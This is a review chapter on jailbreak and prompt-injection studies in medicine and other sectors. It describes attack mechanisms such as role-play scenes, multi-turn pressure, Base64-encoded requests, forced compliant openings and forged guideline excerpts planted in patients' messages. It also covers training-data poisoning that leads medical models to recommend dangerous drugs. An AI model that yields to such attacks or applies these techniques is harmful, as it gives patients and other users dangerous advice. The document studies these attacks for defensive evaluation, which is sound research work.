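# Jailbreak studies in medicine, finance, law and transport: what they add to general red-teaming

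## What a jailbreak study is and what would count as new knowledge

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training or rules should stop. The name comes from the iPhone, whose owners "jailbroke" the operating system to reach features that Apple had locked. ChatGPT users were trading jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022. Academics then began studying them as a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming for generative models, counted two papers for January 2023 and 57 for February 2024. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a computer-security term for a survey that sorts a field's findings, catalogued 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences.

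Much of this work relies on general benchmarks, which are test sets of harmful requests not tied to one field, such as requests for weapons instructions, malware or hate speech. Since 2024, a growing number of papers have instead tried known attacks on the questions, rules or products of a single sector. These studies now cover medicine, finance, law and transport. They usually report that the attack worked, which is unsurprising on its own because the same attacks had already worked elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether they found anything that general testing had not.

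### Why refusal training can fail

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. Refusal training changes how the model tends to respond but does not reliably delete what it knows, so a model that declines to explain something can often still explain it.

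Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal fails, and researchers still build on both. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer in an eager, compliant manner. The model followed this instruction because it looked harmless, then went on to answer because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting.

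The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities it was never trained to use safely. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters, but its safety training had probably never included a harmful request in that form. It responded to encoded requests with instructions for making controlled substances, among other things. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

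Mismatched generalization gives sector studies their best theoretical support. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that accept images as well as text, reports that it occurs especially in "long-tail" domains, subjects that come up too rarely for safety training to cover them well. If the vocabulary of a compliance department or a hospital ethics committee is such a domain, a known attack should work better there than on a request for a bomb recipe. It could also work worse, because developers have obvious reasons to worry about medical and legal advice and may have trained on it more heavily than on most subjects. Researchers can only find out which is true of a given model by comparing the two.

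Qi and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that standard safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why attacks on the opening of an answer work so well. Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one finding that 50 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) carry safety behaviour in Llama models, and another that interfering with a single neuron is enough to bypass it.

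None of this has to be permanent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at each position in an answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average over three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the answer. Newer commercial models refuse plainly worded harmful requests more reliably than their predecessors, but Mia and colleagues warn that this does not show resistance to jailbreaks, which is a separate property and needs its own test.

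### The parts of a study

Nearly every jailbreak study has the same structure, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out formally in another *SoK*. The researcher starts with a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse. An attack *T* rewrites it as *T(P)*. The target model *M* receives *T(P)* and returns a response, *R = M(T(P))*. A judge then decides whether *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge sees *P* but not *T(P)*, because the attack may have changed the wording too much for anyone to match the response to the rewritten request.

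The judge may be a person, a word list or another language model. Some early work simply searched the answer for stock phrases of apology and counted a success wherever it found none; later studies more often ask a language model for a verdict. From the verdicts comes the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that a study counts as successful. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula:

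ASR = (1 / |*D*|) × Σ *I*(*Qᵢ*)

Here *D* is the test set, *Qᵢ* is one adversarial query in it, and *I* equals 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. The criterion for compliance differs from study to study, so the same percentage can mean different things in two papers.

*Jailbroken* is a good example of a jailbreak study. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming of their own models, so the companies could already have trained against them. They added 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused to answer. They did not look at this larger set until they had collected their data, so they could not tune attacks to it. They classed each response as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. Attacks built on their two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 in the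 smaller set. They told both companies before publication and withheld the exact prompts for the strongest attacks. Researchers still disagree about whether to withhold such prompts.

They scored an on-topic answer as a success for the attacker whether or not it was correct. That is reasonable for studying the refusal mechanism, but much less so if the worry is that a nurse will act on a wrong drug dose.

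A study also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker using an ordinary chat window, who could not see the model's internals, change the operator's standing instructions or edit the conversation history. Security researchers call this black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute an attack from them. Attackers may also be adaptive, changing their approach in response to the defence or to the model's earlier answers. In sector work, the threat model often determines whether a result matters. The user may be the attacker, as when a trader talks a chatbot into helping conceal misconduct, or the victim, as when a patient's chatbot has read a planted article, probably without the patient ever finding out.

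Four families of attack recur in the sector literature:

- Role-play attacks give the model a character to play or set the request inside a fiction, so that the harmful answer appears to belong to the story.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several exchanges, each fairly mild taken alone, and let the accumulated context steer the model towards an answer it would have refused at the outset.
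- Attacks with text hidden in images move some or all of the request into a picture, where safety training done mainly on written prompts may not carry over.
- Prompt injection is text slipped into what a model reads, by someone other than its user or operator, that the model then treats as instruction or fact. The text may sit in a web page, a retrieved document or the output of another program.

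Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, and authors distinguish them differently. Lin and colleagues define injection by its aim, which is to hijack the model's intended task. Mia and colleagues separate how an attack enters from what it is meant to achieve, and count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. Under their rule, a planted document that makes a chatbot repeat a false medical claim may not be a jailbreak, because the chatbot may have had no policy against the claim. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem, because more refusal training would do little to stop a model from repeating false claims in the documents it is given.

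### Rando's objection

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for the 2025 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Javier Rando complained that jailbreaks had become "a new ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures on which teams competed for years to raise a single accuracy score. Rando distinguishes between finding a vulnerability that helps people understand how the security of language models fails and finding a better attack on a known vulnerability. The early papers did the first. They showed that models stop refusing when an attacker manipulates the input, that a computer can search for attacks automatically, and that attacks found on one model often transfer to others. Too many later papers, on Rando's account, alter a method known to work on certain models and report a success rate five per cent higher. Researchers who need an attack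 to test a defence still tend to use GCG, an early automated method, and ignore its slightly improved successors.

Rando compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, so that an attacker can overwrite adjacent memory and take control. A famous paper, "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit", explained the technique. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, the academic contributions that counted after that were new kinds of attack and defence, and academics did not write hundreds of papers on one more buffer overflow. The return-into-libc attack, for example, reuses code already in memory, so the attacker doesn't need to inject any. New defences included stack canaries (marker values whose corruption reveals an overflow) and the random placement of programs in memory.

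By this standard, a new fictional scenario does not count as new knowledge, because researchers already know that role-play works, and neither does a new encoding. A small variation that gets round a patch for one specific attack does not count either, because such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando would welcome work that breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, and work that explores new threat models in production systems or new kinds of input.

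The final version of the post records colleagues' replies. Some pointed out that people are poor judges of their own impact, since everyone thinks their current paper is worth writing, and that reviewers should share the job. Rando thought this was a great point. Others defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would rather see newcomers learn on more promising problems. A third group thought the field might be making progress, because real systems have become harder to break. Rando attributed most of that to products being closed and having many components, and held that security against a determined attacker remains unsolved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that researchers had made slow progress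 even on toy problems with earlier systems, and that the problems language models pose are harder and less clearly defined.

One argument for sector studies is that general benchmarks miss regulated harms. A benchmark built around weapons and malware contains few questions about breaching a patient's confidentiality or misleading an investor, and its judge may not detect a bad answer to one. This argument has some merit. Lin and colleagues list domain-specific applications among the open challenges for red-teaming, and they describe a handful of earlier attempts to sort risks by field, including finance and medicine. But filling a gap in coverage does not necessarily produce a new finding. A researcher can write five hundred new questions about securities law, run an old attack on them, and learn only that the attack still works.

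The buffer-overflow comparison also partly supports sector work. Security researchers kept reporting ordinary overflows in particular products long after the technique had lost its academic interest, because the people who made and used those products needed to know. A sector study of a deployed medical chatbot could be valuable for the same reason, but it would have to name the product and test the product itself.

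Publishing incentives push the other way. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the preprint server where much of this literature first appears, limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap and reported 40,363 submissions for September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv had complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers slicing one study into several articles. Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

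The cap applies to every subject and responds to a flood of AI-assisted writing, so it is evidence that narrow papers have become easy to produce, not a judgment on jailbreak research. Papers that run an existing attack on a new sector's questions are among the easiest to produce, unless professionals write the questions and judge the answers.

### A test for the sector studies

The chapters that follow put the same five questions to every case. The test is this reference's own and has no standing in the field. Does the study show:

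1. a new mechanism;
2. a known mechanism that works measurably better or worse in the sector than on a matched control;
3. a harm that a general judge would miss;
4. a consequence in a working system; or
5. a defence that holds?

A study has added something if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes. Rando asks for a new mechanism, which is the hardest contribution to find because almost all sector studies start from attacks that other people invented.

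A matched control is a comparison run that differs only in the thing under study. For example, it could use the same attack, model and judge, but a question from outside the sector. Suppose a role-play attack succeeds on 60% of questions about medical ethics. If it also succeeds on 60% of general questions, the study has replicated an old result with new material. If it succeeds on only 20% of general questions, something about medicine is weakening the model's refusals, and developers would want to know what. A medical success rate well below the control would be just as informative, though authors have less reason to look for it.

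The question about judges tests the sector authors' claim that a word list or a general-purpose model misses some dangerous answers. To pass, a study has to produce answers that such a judge would accept and that a specialist, such as a pharmacist or a compliance officer, would recognise as dangerous, not just assert that they must exist.

A working system means a product with its filters, document search and connections to other software in place, as opposed to a bare model that a researcher queries directly. The filters may stop an answer that the bare model would have given, but Mia and colleagues found that an AI agent (a model that plans and uses tools over many steps) can return a harmless final answer after its planning, memory or tool use has already gone wrong.

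A defence works if it both leaves the system usable and survives an adaptive attack by someone who knows it is there. Lin and colleagues call it "overkill" when a model refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words. Such questions are routine in a hospital or a law office. A poisons unit has to ask about lethal doses, and a defence lawyer has to ask how a fraud worked.

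## A known role-play attack applied to medical ethics

Medical ethics may well be one of the less common topics that safety training covers thinly. People ask chatbots about hiding a test result or buying a kidney less often than they ask about bombs, and the right answer can depend on the country. In *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried a published role-play attack on such questions, using Chinese medical ethics as the standard. They concluded that models did worse on medical ethics than on bomb-making. If they are right, a benchmark built around weapons would miss this weakness.

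### The experiment and its scoring

Huang and colleagues started from DeepInception, a 2023 attack that sets a request inside an imagined scene. They wrote three scenes for each of eight themes: commercial surrogacy, organ trafficking, the blood trade, concealing a positive HIV test, inciting minors to suicide, medical bribery, illicit drug manufacture and fetal sex identification, which Chinese law forbids for non-medical purposes. One scene involves a police officer tracking the black market in organs. Each dialogue had at least two turns and began with harmless questions. They put the 24 dialogues to seven models between August and November 2025 and collected 168 answers.

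The researchers graded each answer on seven levels. The top two are for ethical answers, and the highest also requires the answer to be helpful. A refusal or an irrelevant reply scores 0. General information that could assist a crime scores −1 with a warning and −2 without one. Actionable detail scores −3 with a warning and −4 without one. Any negative score counts as a successful attack.

When the researchers asked about the eight themes directly, nearly every model refused or explained the legal and ethical risks, and the success rate was close to zero. In the role-play dialogues, they counted 138 harmful answers out of 168, or 82.1%. The low threshold for success explains little of the increase, because 72.6% of all answers contained actionable detail, and more than half of those carried no warning.

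However, the attack added a persona, a scene and extra turns all at once, so we cannot tell from the jump over the baseline which of them mattered. It may also have changed the request, since a police officer who asks how organ traffickers operate is not asking quite the same thing as someone who wants to sell a kidney. Huang and colleagues do not state in their methods section who graded the answers or how often two graders agreed, which matters because the scale depends on judging whether a detail is "actionable".

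The published figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a success rate of 76.2% for concealing HIV status, but the results table gives 86%. The same table gives 76% for the blood trade, so the two entries may have been swapped. That would fit the severity scores, which were mildest for HIV (−49) and among the worst for the blood trade (−61). The text reports 138 harmful answers in total, but the rates for the seven models imply 143 and the rates for the eight themes imply 139. These discrepancies don't change the finding that the attack usually worked, but they make any comparison that depends on a handful of answers less reliable.

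### What 24 dialogues can show

Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, resisted the attack best, giving harmful answers in 9 of 24 cases (38%). GPT-5 was second, with 15 of 24 (63%). The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against the other five models.

Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025), in *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security*, a proposed test protocol without results of its own, recommend giving such rates with a Wilson interval. This is a range of plausible values for the true rate, and it works better than the usual textbook formula in small samples:

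(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of dialogues, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Claude, *p* is 0.375 and *n* is 24. The midpoint comes to 0.392 and the margin to 0.181, so the interval runs from about 21% to 57%. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Model | Harmful answers out of 24 | Rate | 95% interval |
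|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 9 | 38% | 21–57% |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 63% | 43–79% |
| Doubao | 23 | 96% | 80–99% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | 24 each | 100% | 86–100% |

The study shows that Claude and GPT-5 resisted better than the other five models, but not that Claude resisted better than GPT-5. The two models' intervals overlap, but both faced the same dialogues, so a paired test can detect smaller differences. Huang and colleagues list one such test in their methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which here ranks the differences between two models theme by theme. However, they report only a broader test, which shows that the seven models were not all alike. In their table, Claude scored better than GPT-5 on six themes and worse on two. The smaller Wilcoxon rank sum for these scores is 6.5, and it would have to be 3 or less to be significant at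 the 5% level.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the 24 dialogues as independent. Three scenes about organ trafficking are similar, so a model that complies in one is more likely to comply in the others. The usual correction is to divide *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of dialogues per theme and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 24 dialogues would carry as much information as 12 independent ones, and Claude's interval would widen to about 16–65%. The researchers also did not draw the themes at random from medical practice, so the intervals do not apply to medical ethics as a whole.

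Huang and colleagues attribute Claude's result to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles. They did not test that explanation, and the seven models differ in many other ways. Their notes on Claude's behavior are more useful. Claude doubted users' claimed identities, and it referred those who claimed to be lawyers to official case databases and those who claimed to be novelists to documentary sources. The researchers also considered this a fault, since a real professional would have left without the information.

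### The bomb-making comparison

Huang and colleagues included "manufacturing bombs" as a control theme and call the gap between it and the medical themes significant. They do not report how many bomb-making dialogues they ran, whether these used the same kinds of persona and number of turns, or which statistical test they applied. If the control followed the plan for the other themes, it had three dialogues per model and 21 answers in all.

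Their explanation is a version of mismatched generalization. They argue that bomb-making is clear-cut and common in training data, whereas violations of medical ethics take many forms and human labellers may disagree about them. This is plausible, but bomb-making is an extreme control. It is a standard example of a request that a chatbot should refuse, so safeguards on almost any other subject might look weak beside it. The comparison may show that models refuse bomb-making requests unusually reliably, while showing little about medicine.

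The study's results hint that unfamiliarity with the themes was not the main problem. Illicit drug manufacture is one of the eight "medical" themes, but general red-teaming has covered it since at least *Jailbroken*. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the models should have resisted the attack noticeably better on drugs than on the more specialised themes. The attack succeeded in 81% of the drug dialogues, the same rate as for organ trafficking, medical bribery and fetal sex identification. The answers about drugs were somewhat less severe, with the second-lowest severity total of the eight themes, so familiarity may have a small effect.

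*Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with a different attack. The researchers disguised 1,000 harmful requests with two simple ciphers, in English, Spanish and Hindi, and sent them to GPT-4 in April 2024. Across all conditions, the attacks succeeded on 71% of requests about violence, 68% about drugs and 66% about self-harm, so the subjects closer to medicine were, if anything, slightly better protected. This suggests that the ordering of subjects may depend on the attack, but it does not refute Huang and colleagues, because the model was older and the requests came from a general safety dataset.

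The harms in the comparison also differ in kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial surrogacy is legal in some English-speaking countries and regions, and that a Chinese standard puts international models at a disadvantage. A model that explains how to arrange a surrogacy may be following another country's rules. But the models did show some resistance to direct requests, which the role-play had to overcome.

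A convincing control would use the researchers' existing scenes and grading scale with several general subjects, some common and some obscure. Other groups could run this comparison, since the paper's appendix includes the prompts and the 168 dialogues are available on request.

### Larger medical tests

Huang and colleagues call their study the first jailbreak evaluation of medical ethics, but Zhang, Lou and Wang (2025) had already tested jailbreaks in medical contexts. In *Towards Safe AI Clinicians*, they ran three black-box attacks on seven models and found leading commercial and open models highly vulnerable. They also added an automated judge adapted to medicine and examined further training as a defence. Huang and colleagues added the Chinese standard and themes, such as fetal sex identification, that a benchmark written in the United States would probably leave out.

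Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *CARES*. They had four language models write requests under eight principles, including patient privacy, clinical ethics and health misinformation, at four levels of harm from harmless to severe. They then disguised each request in three ways: indirect questioning, substituted words and role-play. After filtering, they published more than 18,000 prompts.

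The researchers disguised the harmless requests in the same ways, so they could measure needless refusal as well as compliance. Their Safety Score gives one point for answering a harmless request and nothing for refusing or hedging. For a severely harmful request, only a refusal earns the point. A cautious answer earns full credit on a mildly harmful request and half credit on a moderately harmful one. The penalty for refusing harmless requests is fairly weak, since a model that refused everything would score 0.75 if the four levels were equally common.

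All models scored lower when the requests were disguised, and role-play and indirect questioning worked better than substituted words. Chen and colleagues also found that models had the most trouble with the harmless and the most harmful prompts. They suspect that a disguise makes a harmful request look safer and a safe one look more suspicious. An attack success rate of the kind Huang and colleagues report would not capture the effect on safe requests. The automated judge agreed with the researchers on 196 of the 200 answers they checked by hand; Huang and colleagues report no such check. But *CARES* has no requests from outside medicine, so it cannot show whether medical prompts are easier to disguise than others.

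Huang and colleagues used the same dialogues for every model, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) measured the effect of adapting. It extended each of 466 questions that patients might ask into a four-turn conversation in which the user responds to caution with urgency, claims of authority or emotional pressure. With follow-ups written in advance, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 59% of the time by the fourth turn. When another model read the conversation and chose its own tactics, the rate rose to 79%. Letting the attacker reword each message but keeping the order of tactics fixed made almost no difference, so the increase came from choosing the tactics.

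They then ran the same attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the opening question, the two models' rates of unsafe answers were statistically indistinguishable, at 35% for GPT-4.1-mini and 32% for Claude. By the fourth turn, the rate had risen to 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1% for Claude. With 466 conversations per model, the Wilson intervals are about 75–82% and 3–6%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Claude also pointed out the manipulation more often as the conversations went on, in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth. This resembles the suspicion of claimed identities that Huang and colleagues noticed in an earlier Claude model.

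One weakness of Sheoran and Hao's study is that GPT-4o-mini both played the attacker and judged the answers, and it saw only the latest exchange when judging. Another is that the unsafe rate for questions inviting a diagnosis was already 70% at the first turn, before any pressure was applied, so the benchmark partly measures ordinary overconfidence. Still, a hospital that compared these two models on single questions would have missed the most important difference between them. The researchers did not test whether the models would differ as sharply on questions about fraud or weapons.

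Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, used no jailbreak at all. They collected ten templates for doctors' sick notes and plainly asked three commercial models to change a name, a date or a diagnosis, 6,300 times in total. Gemini 2.5 never refused, and GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66%, but its refusals depended heavily on the format:

| Format of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusals |
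|---|---|
| Image | 100% |
| PDF | 91.1% |
| Text pasted into the prompt | 7.0% |

Researchers more often find that a model refuses a request in text and grants it in an image, the opposite of Claude's pattern. Claude's pattern may be partly sensible, because a forged image is more useful to someone skipping work than a few altered lines of text. The study has no harmless comparison, such as changing the name on an invitation. A refusal rate of zero is also hard to interpret, because filling in a template can be legitimate and half the requests did not mention that the document was a doctor's note.

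Most jailbreak studies stop once the model has complied, but the strongest part of this one tested whether the output would deceive the people it was meant for. The researchers selected edited images with no visible mistakes, mixed them with unaltered templates, and asked 116 people to imagine that they were teaching assistants checking excuses for missed exams. The participants flagged only 125 of 348 altered notes.

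### Models trained further on medical data

Developers often build medical models by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on medical material. This might make the model more careful by exposing it to professional norms, or it might weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it.

The early evidence pointed to the second possibility. *MedSafetyBench*, which Tessa Han and colleagues published in 2024, tested models against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. According to Yadav and Yadav's summary, publicly available medical models readily complied with harmful medical and general requests. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues also showed that further training on safety examples could reduce harmful answers. Wang and colleagues point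 out that the benchmark used direct requests, so it measured willingness to comply rather than resistance to attack.

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks in *CLINIC*, a benchmark covering 15 languages. In widely used languages such as English and Chinese, three medical models resisted 39% to 40% of the attacks, while three commercial models resisted 62% to 69%. Medical training may not explain the gap, because the medical models were small open ones, and DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, resisted only 38%. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare the medical models with the general models they were built from, so the results don't separate the effects of size, medical training and the developers' own safety work. Chen and colleagues found some medical models competitive with general ones on *CARES*, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing the gap to medical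 training.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, came closer to a matched comparison. They put 1,100 dangerous but realistically worded medical questions to 15 models, including several versions of the same two general models:

| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 1.6% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B | general | 4.5% |
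| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | medical | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | medical | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | medical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | medical | 22.6% |
| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B | general | 26.9% |

Every version with further training gave more unsafe answers than the model it started from. Medical content alone cannot explain this, because general training increased unsafe answers in Llama about as much as the least harmful medical training did, and increased them in Qwen more than medical training did. The three medical versions of Llama ranged from 4.8% to 61.2% unsafe answers, so how a developer carries out the training seems to matter far more than its subject. Anyone choosing a medical model would have to test that particular model.

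Results from a simulated hospital robot also give little reason to expect medical training to make models safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models harmful commands such as ignoring an alarm or blocking a nurse. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall benefit from the medical training.

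A separate danger is that someone deliberately corrupts the training data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned models on corrupted answers and, as a control, on clean answers to the same tasks. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 1% of patients before fine-tuning, 0.5% after training on the clean answers and 60% after training on the corrupted answers. Its scores on standard medical exams hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only those scores would not notice the sabotage. This is good evidence that corrupted data can make a medical model give dangerous recommendations. It does not show that ordinary medical training weakens refusals, because the researchers did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

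Li and colleagues cite earlier general research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful, as do Nakao and Takemoto. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training is shallow, which would leave later training relatively little to undo. The medical studies add estimates of how much protection particular models lose, and evidence that the loss varies greatly.

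### The five questions applied

None of these studies found a new mechanism. Role-play, conversational pressure and the weakening of refusals by fine-tuning were all familiar from general research.

Among the studies covered here, only Huang and colleagues directly try to show that an attack works better on medicine than on another subject. They use a bomb-making control, but report too little about it to support that conclusion. Li and colleagues' table is a better control for fine-tuning, and it suggests that medical training in itself is no worse for safety than other training.

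Huang and colleagues probably come closest to showing a harm that a general judge would miss. A judge trained on American norms might well accept an answer about commercial surrogacy or fetal sex identification that a Chinese ethics committee would reject. Nobody has yet run such a judge on their 168 answers, although this would take very little work.

Yadav and Yadav came closest to showing a practical consequence, because they found that people accept the forgeries. However, their participants were imagining that they were teaching assistants, and no university or employer tested its own procedure for checking notes.

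Several of the studies tested defences. Nakao and Takemoto found that a safety reminder in the prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models. Yang and colleagues rephrased each input before passing it to the model. This weakened the attacks on GPT-4o, but much less when the poisoned training data included rephrased prompts. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the disguise in a prompt and remind the model about it, which helped the weaker models most. They trained and tested it on the same three disguises, so it is unknown whether it works on others. Sheoran and Hao added a warning to any message that a classifier flagged as risky, which cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe answers at the fourth turn from 79% to 27%. But the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions, a rate they consider unacceptable for clinical use.

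## False medical evidence fed to chatbots, in the laboratory and in a deployed product

In most of the role-play studies, the user was trying to get the harmful answer. A patient who asks an honest question can still be harmed if someone else tampers with what the model reads. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory by inserting false medical evidence into simulated patients' messages. A security firm then posed as a user and gave similar material to the public chatbot of Doctronic, an American telehealth company whose software also renews prescriptions in a pilot run by the state of Utah.

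### Altered messages from simulated patients

For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 clinical scenarios and chose a substance for the attack to promote in each. Five physicians rated how much harm the advice could do. They rated the harm as moderate for red ginseng in diabetes, because it might delay proper treatment, and as high for red ginseng in a patient passing blood. The scenarios they rated extremely harmful included one promoting thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

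Each dialogue had six turns. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added text to the patient's message. In seven scenarios, this text used the patient's details to make the substance sound appropriate. In the other five, it presented invented guideline excerpts or meta-analyses (pooled results from several trials) under the names of reputable sources. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, and they checked at the sixth whether the bad advice had persisted.

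They tested three lightweight models, which are cheaper to run than a company's best models, and ran every scenario three times on each. This produced 108 dialogues with injected text and 108 control dialogues without it.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
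| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The models gave unsafe advice in 3.7% of the control dialogues (4 of 108), although the breakdown by type of scenario mentions only one such case. The repeated runs added little information, because all three runs had the same outcome in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and scenario. If we count those combinations instead of dialogues, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 82–98%. Even the lower end of that range is far above the control rate, so the injected text clearly caused the unsafe advice.

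In the opioid scenarios, half of the injected dialogues still contained the bad advice at the sixth turn, but 10 of the 36 controls also contained a milder version of it. Some of this apparent persistence may therefore be the models' ordinary leniency about opioids.

The harm-level results do not match the scenario table. The table lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely harmful ones, which should give 36 and 45 injected dialogues respectively, but the results section reports 45 and 36. The attack failed six times, always on Claude 3 Haiku, with three failures in the thalidomide scenario and three across two scenarios about coughs and flu-like illness. Based on the table, the attack succeeded in 42 of 45 extremely harmful dialogues (93.3%) and 33 of 36 high-harm ones (91.7%). Lee and colleagues report these two percentages with the harm levels reversed. They may have swapped the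 labels, or moved one scenario to a different level after drawing up the table. The difference is under two percentage points, so it does not affect their conclusion.

In October 2025, they tried a revised attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and placing the hidden text in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. In the remaining run, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the control runs. The Wilson intervals are 57–100% for GPT-5 and Gemini and 38–96% for Claude. The results show that larger models were vulnerable too, but five runs per model give only a rough estimate of how often the attack would work, and they don't show whether it would work in the other 11 scenarios.

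All six are general-purpose models that the researchers queried directly. Lee and colleagues call them "commercial medical LLMs", but they did not test a medical product with its own filters and checks. They published only redacted examples of the injected text, and they do not say in their methods section who decided whether each recommendation was unsafe.

A general judge might miss the harm in the ginseng scenarios. A judge trained to look for weapons and hard drugs could easily accept advice to take a herbal supplement, but the physicians considered this advice dangerous for a patient who was bleeding or having cancer treatment. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that output filtering will not catch harmful advice that looks like normal medical advice. They did not test a general judge or an output filter on their dialogues.

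### Why medicine might be unusually exposed to forged evidence

Lee and colleagues argue that models cannot reliably tell a genuine abstract from a fake one in the proper format. This could be a particular weakness in evidence-based fields, where a good adviser should change a recommendation when the evidence changes. A developer can train a model to refuse to tell a stranger how to build a bomb no matter what the user cites, because no new study would make it acceptable. Drug advice, however, does change as regulators withdraw drugs and approve old ones for new purposes. Thalidomide, for example, returned to use as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer. A model whose training data ended a year ago should therefore take an unfamiliar guideline seriously, but it cannot check that the guideline exists unless it can search for it.

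The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of invented evidence. Lee and colleagues tested each scenario with only invented evidence or only text tailored to the patient, so the two cannot be compared on the same case. They say that tailored text alone often failed for drugs contraindicated in pregnancy, but they give no figures. In the results they report, invented evidence succeeded in 42 of 45 dialogues and tailored text in 60 of 63. The attack worked in all 45 ginseng dialogues without invented evidence.

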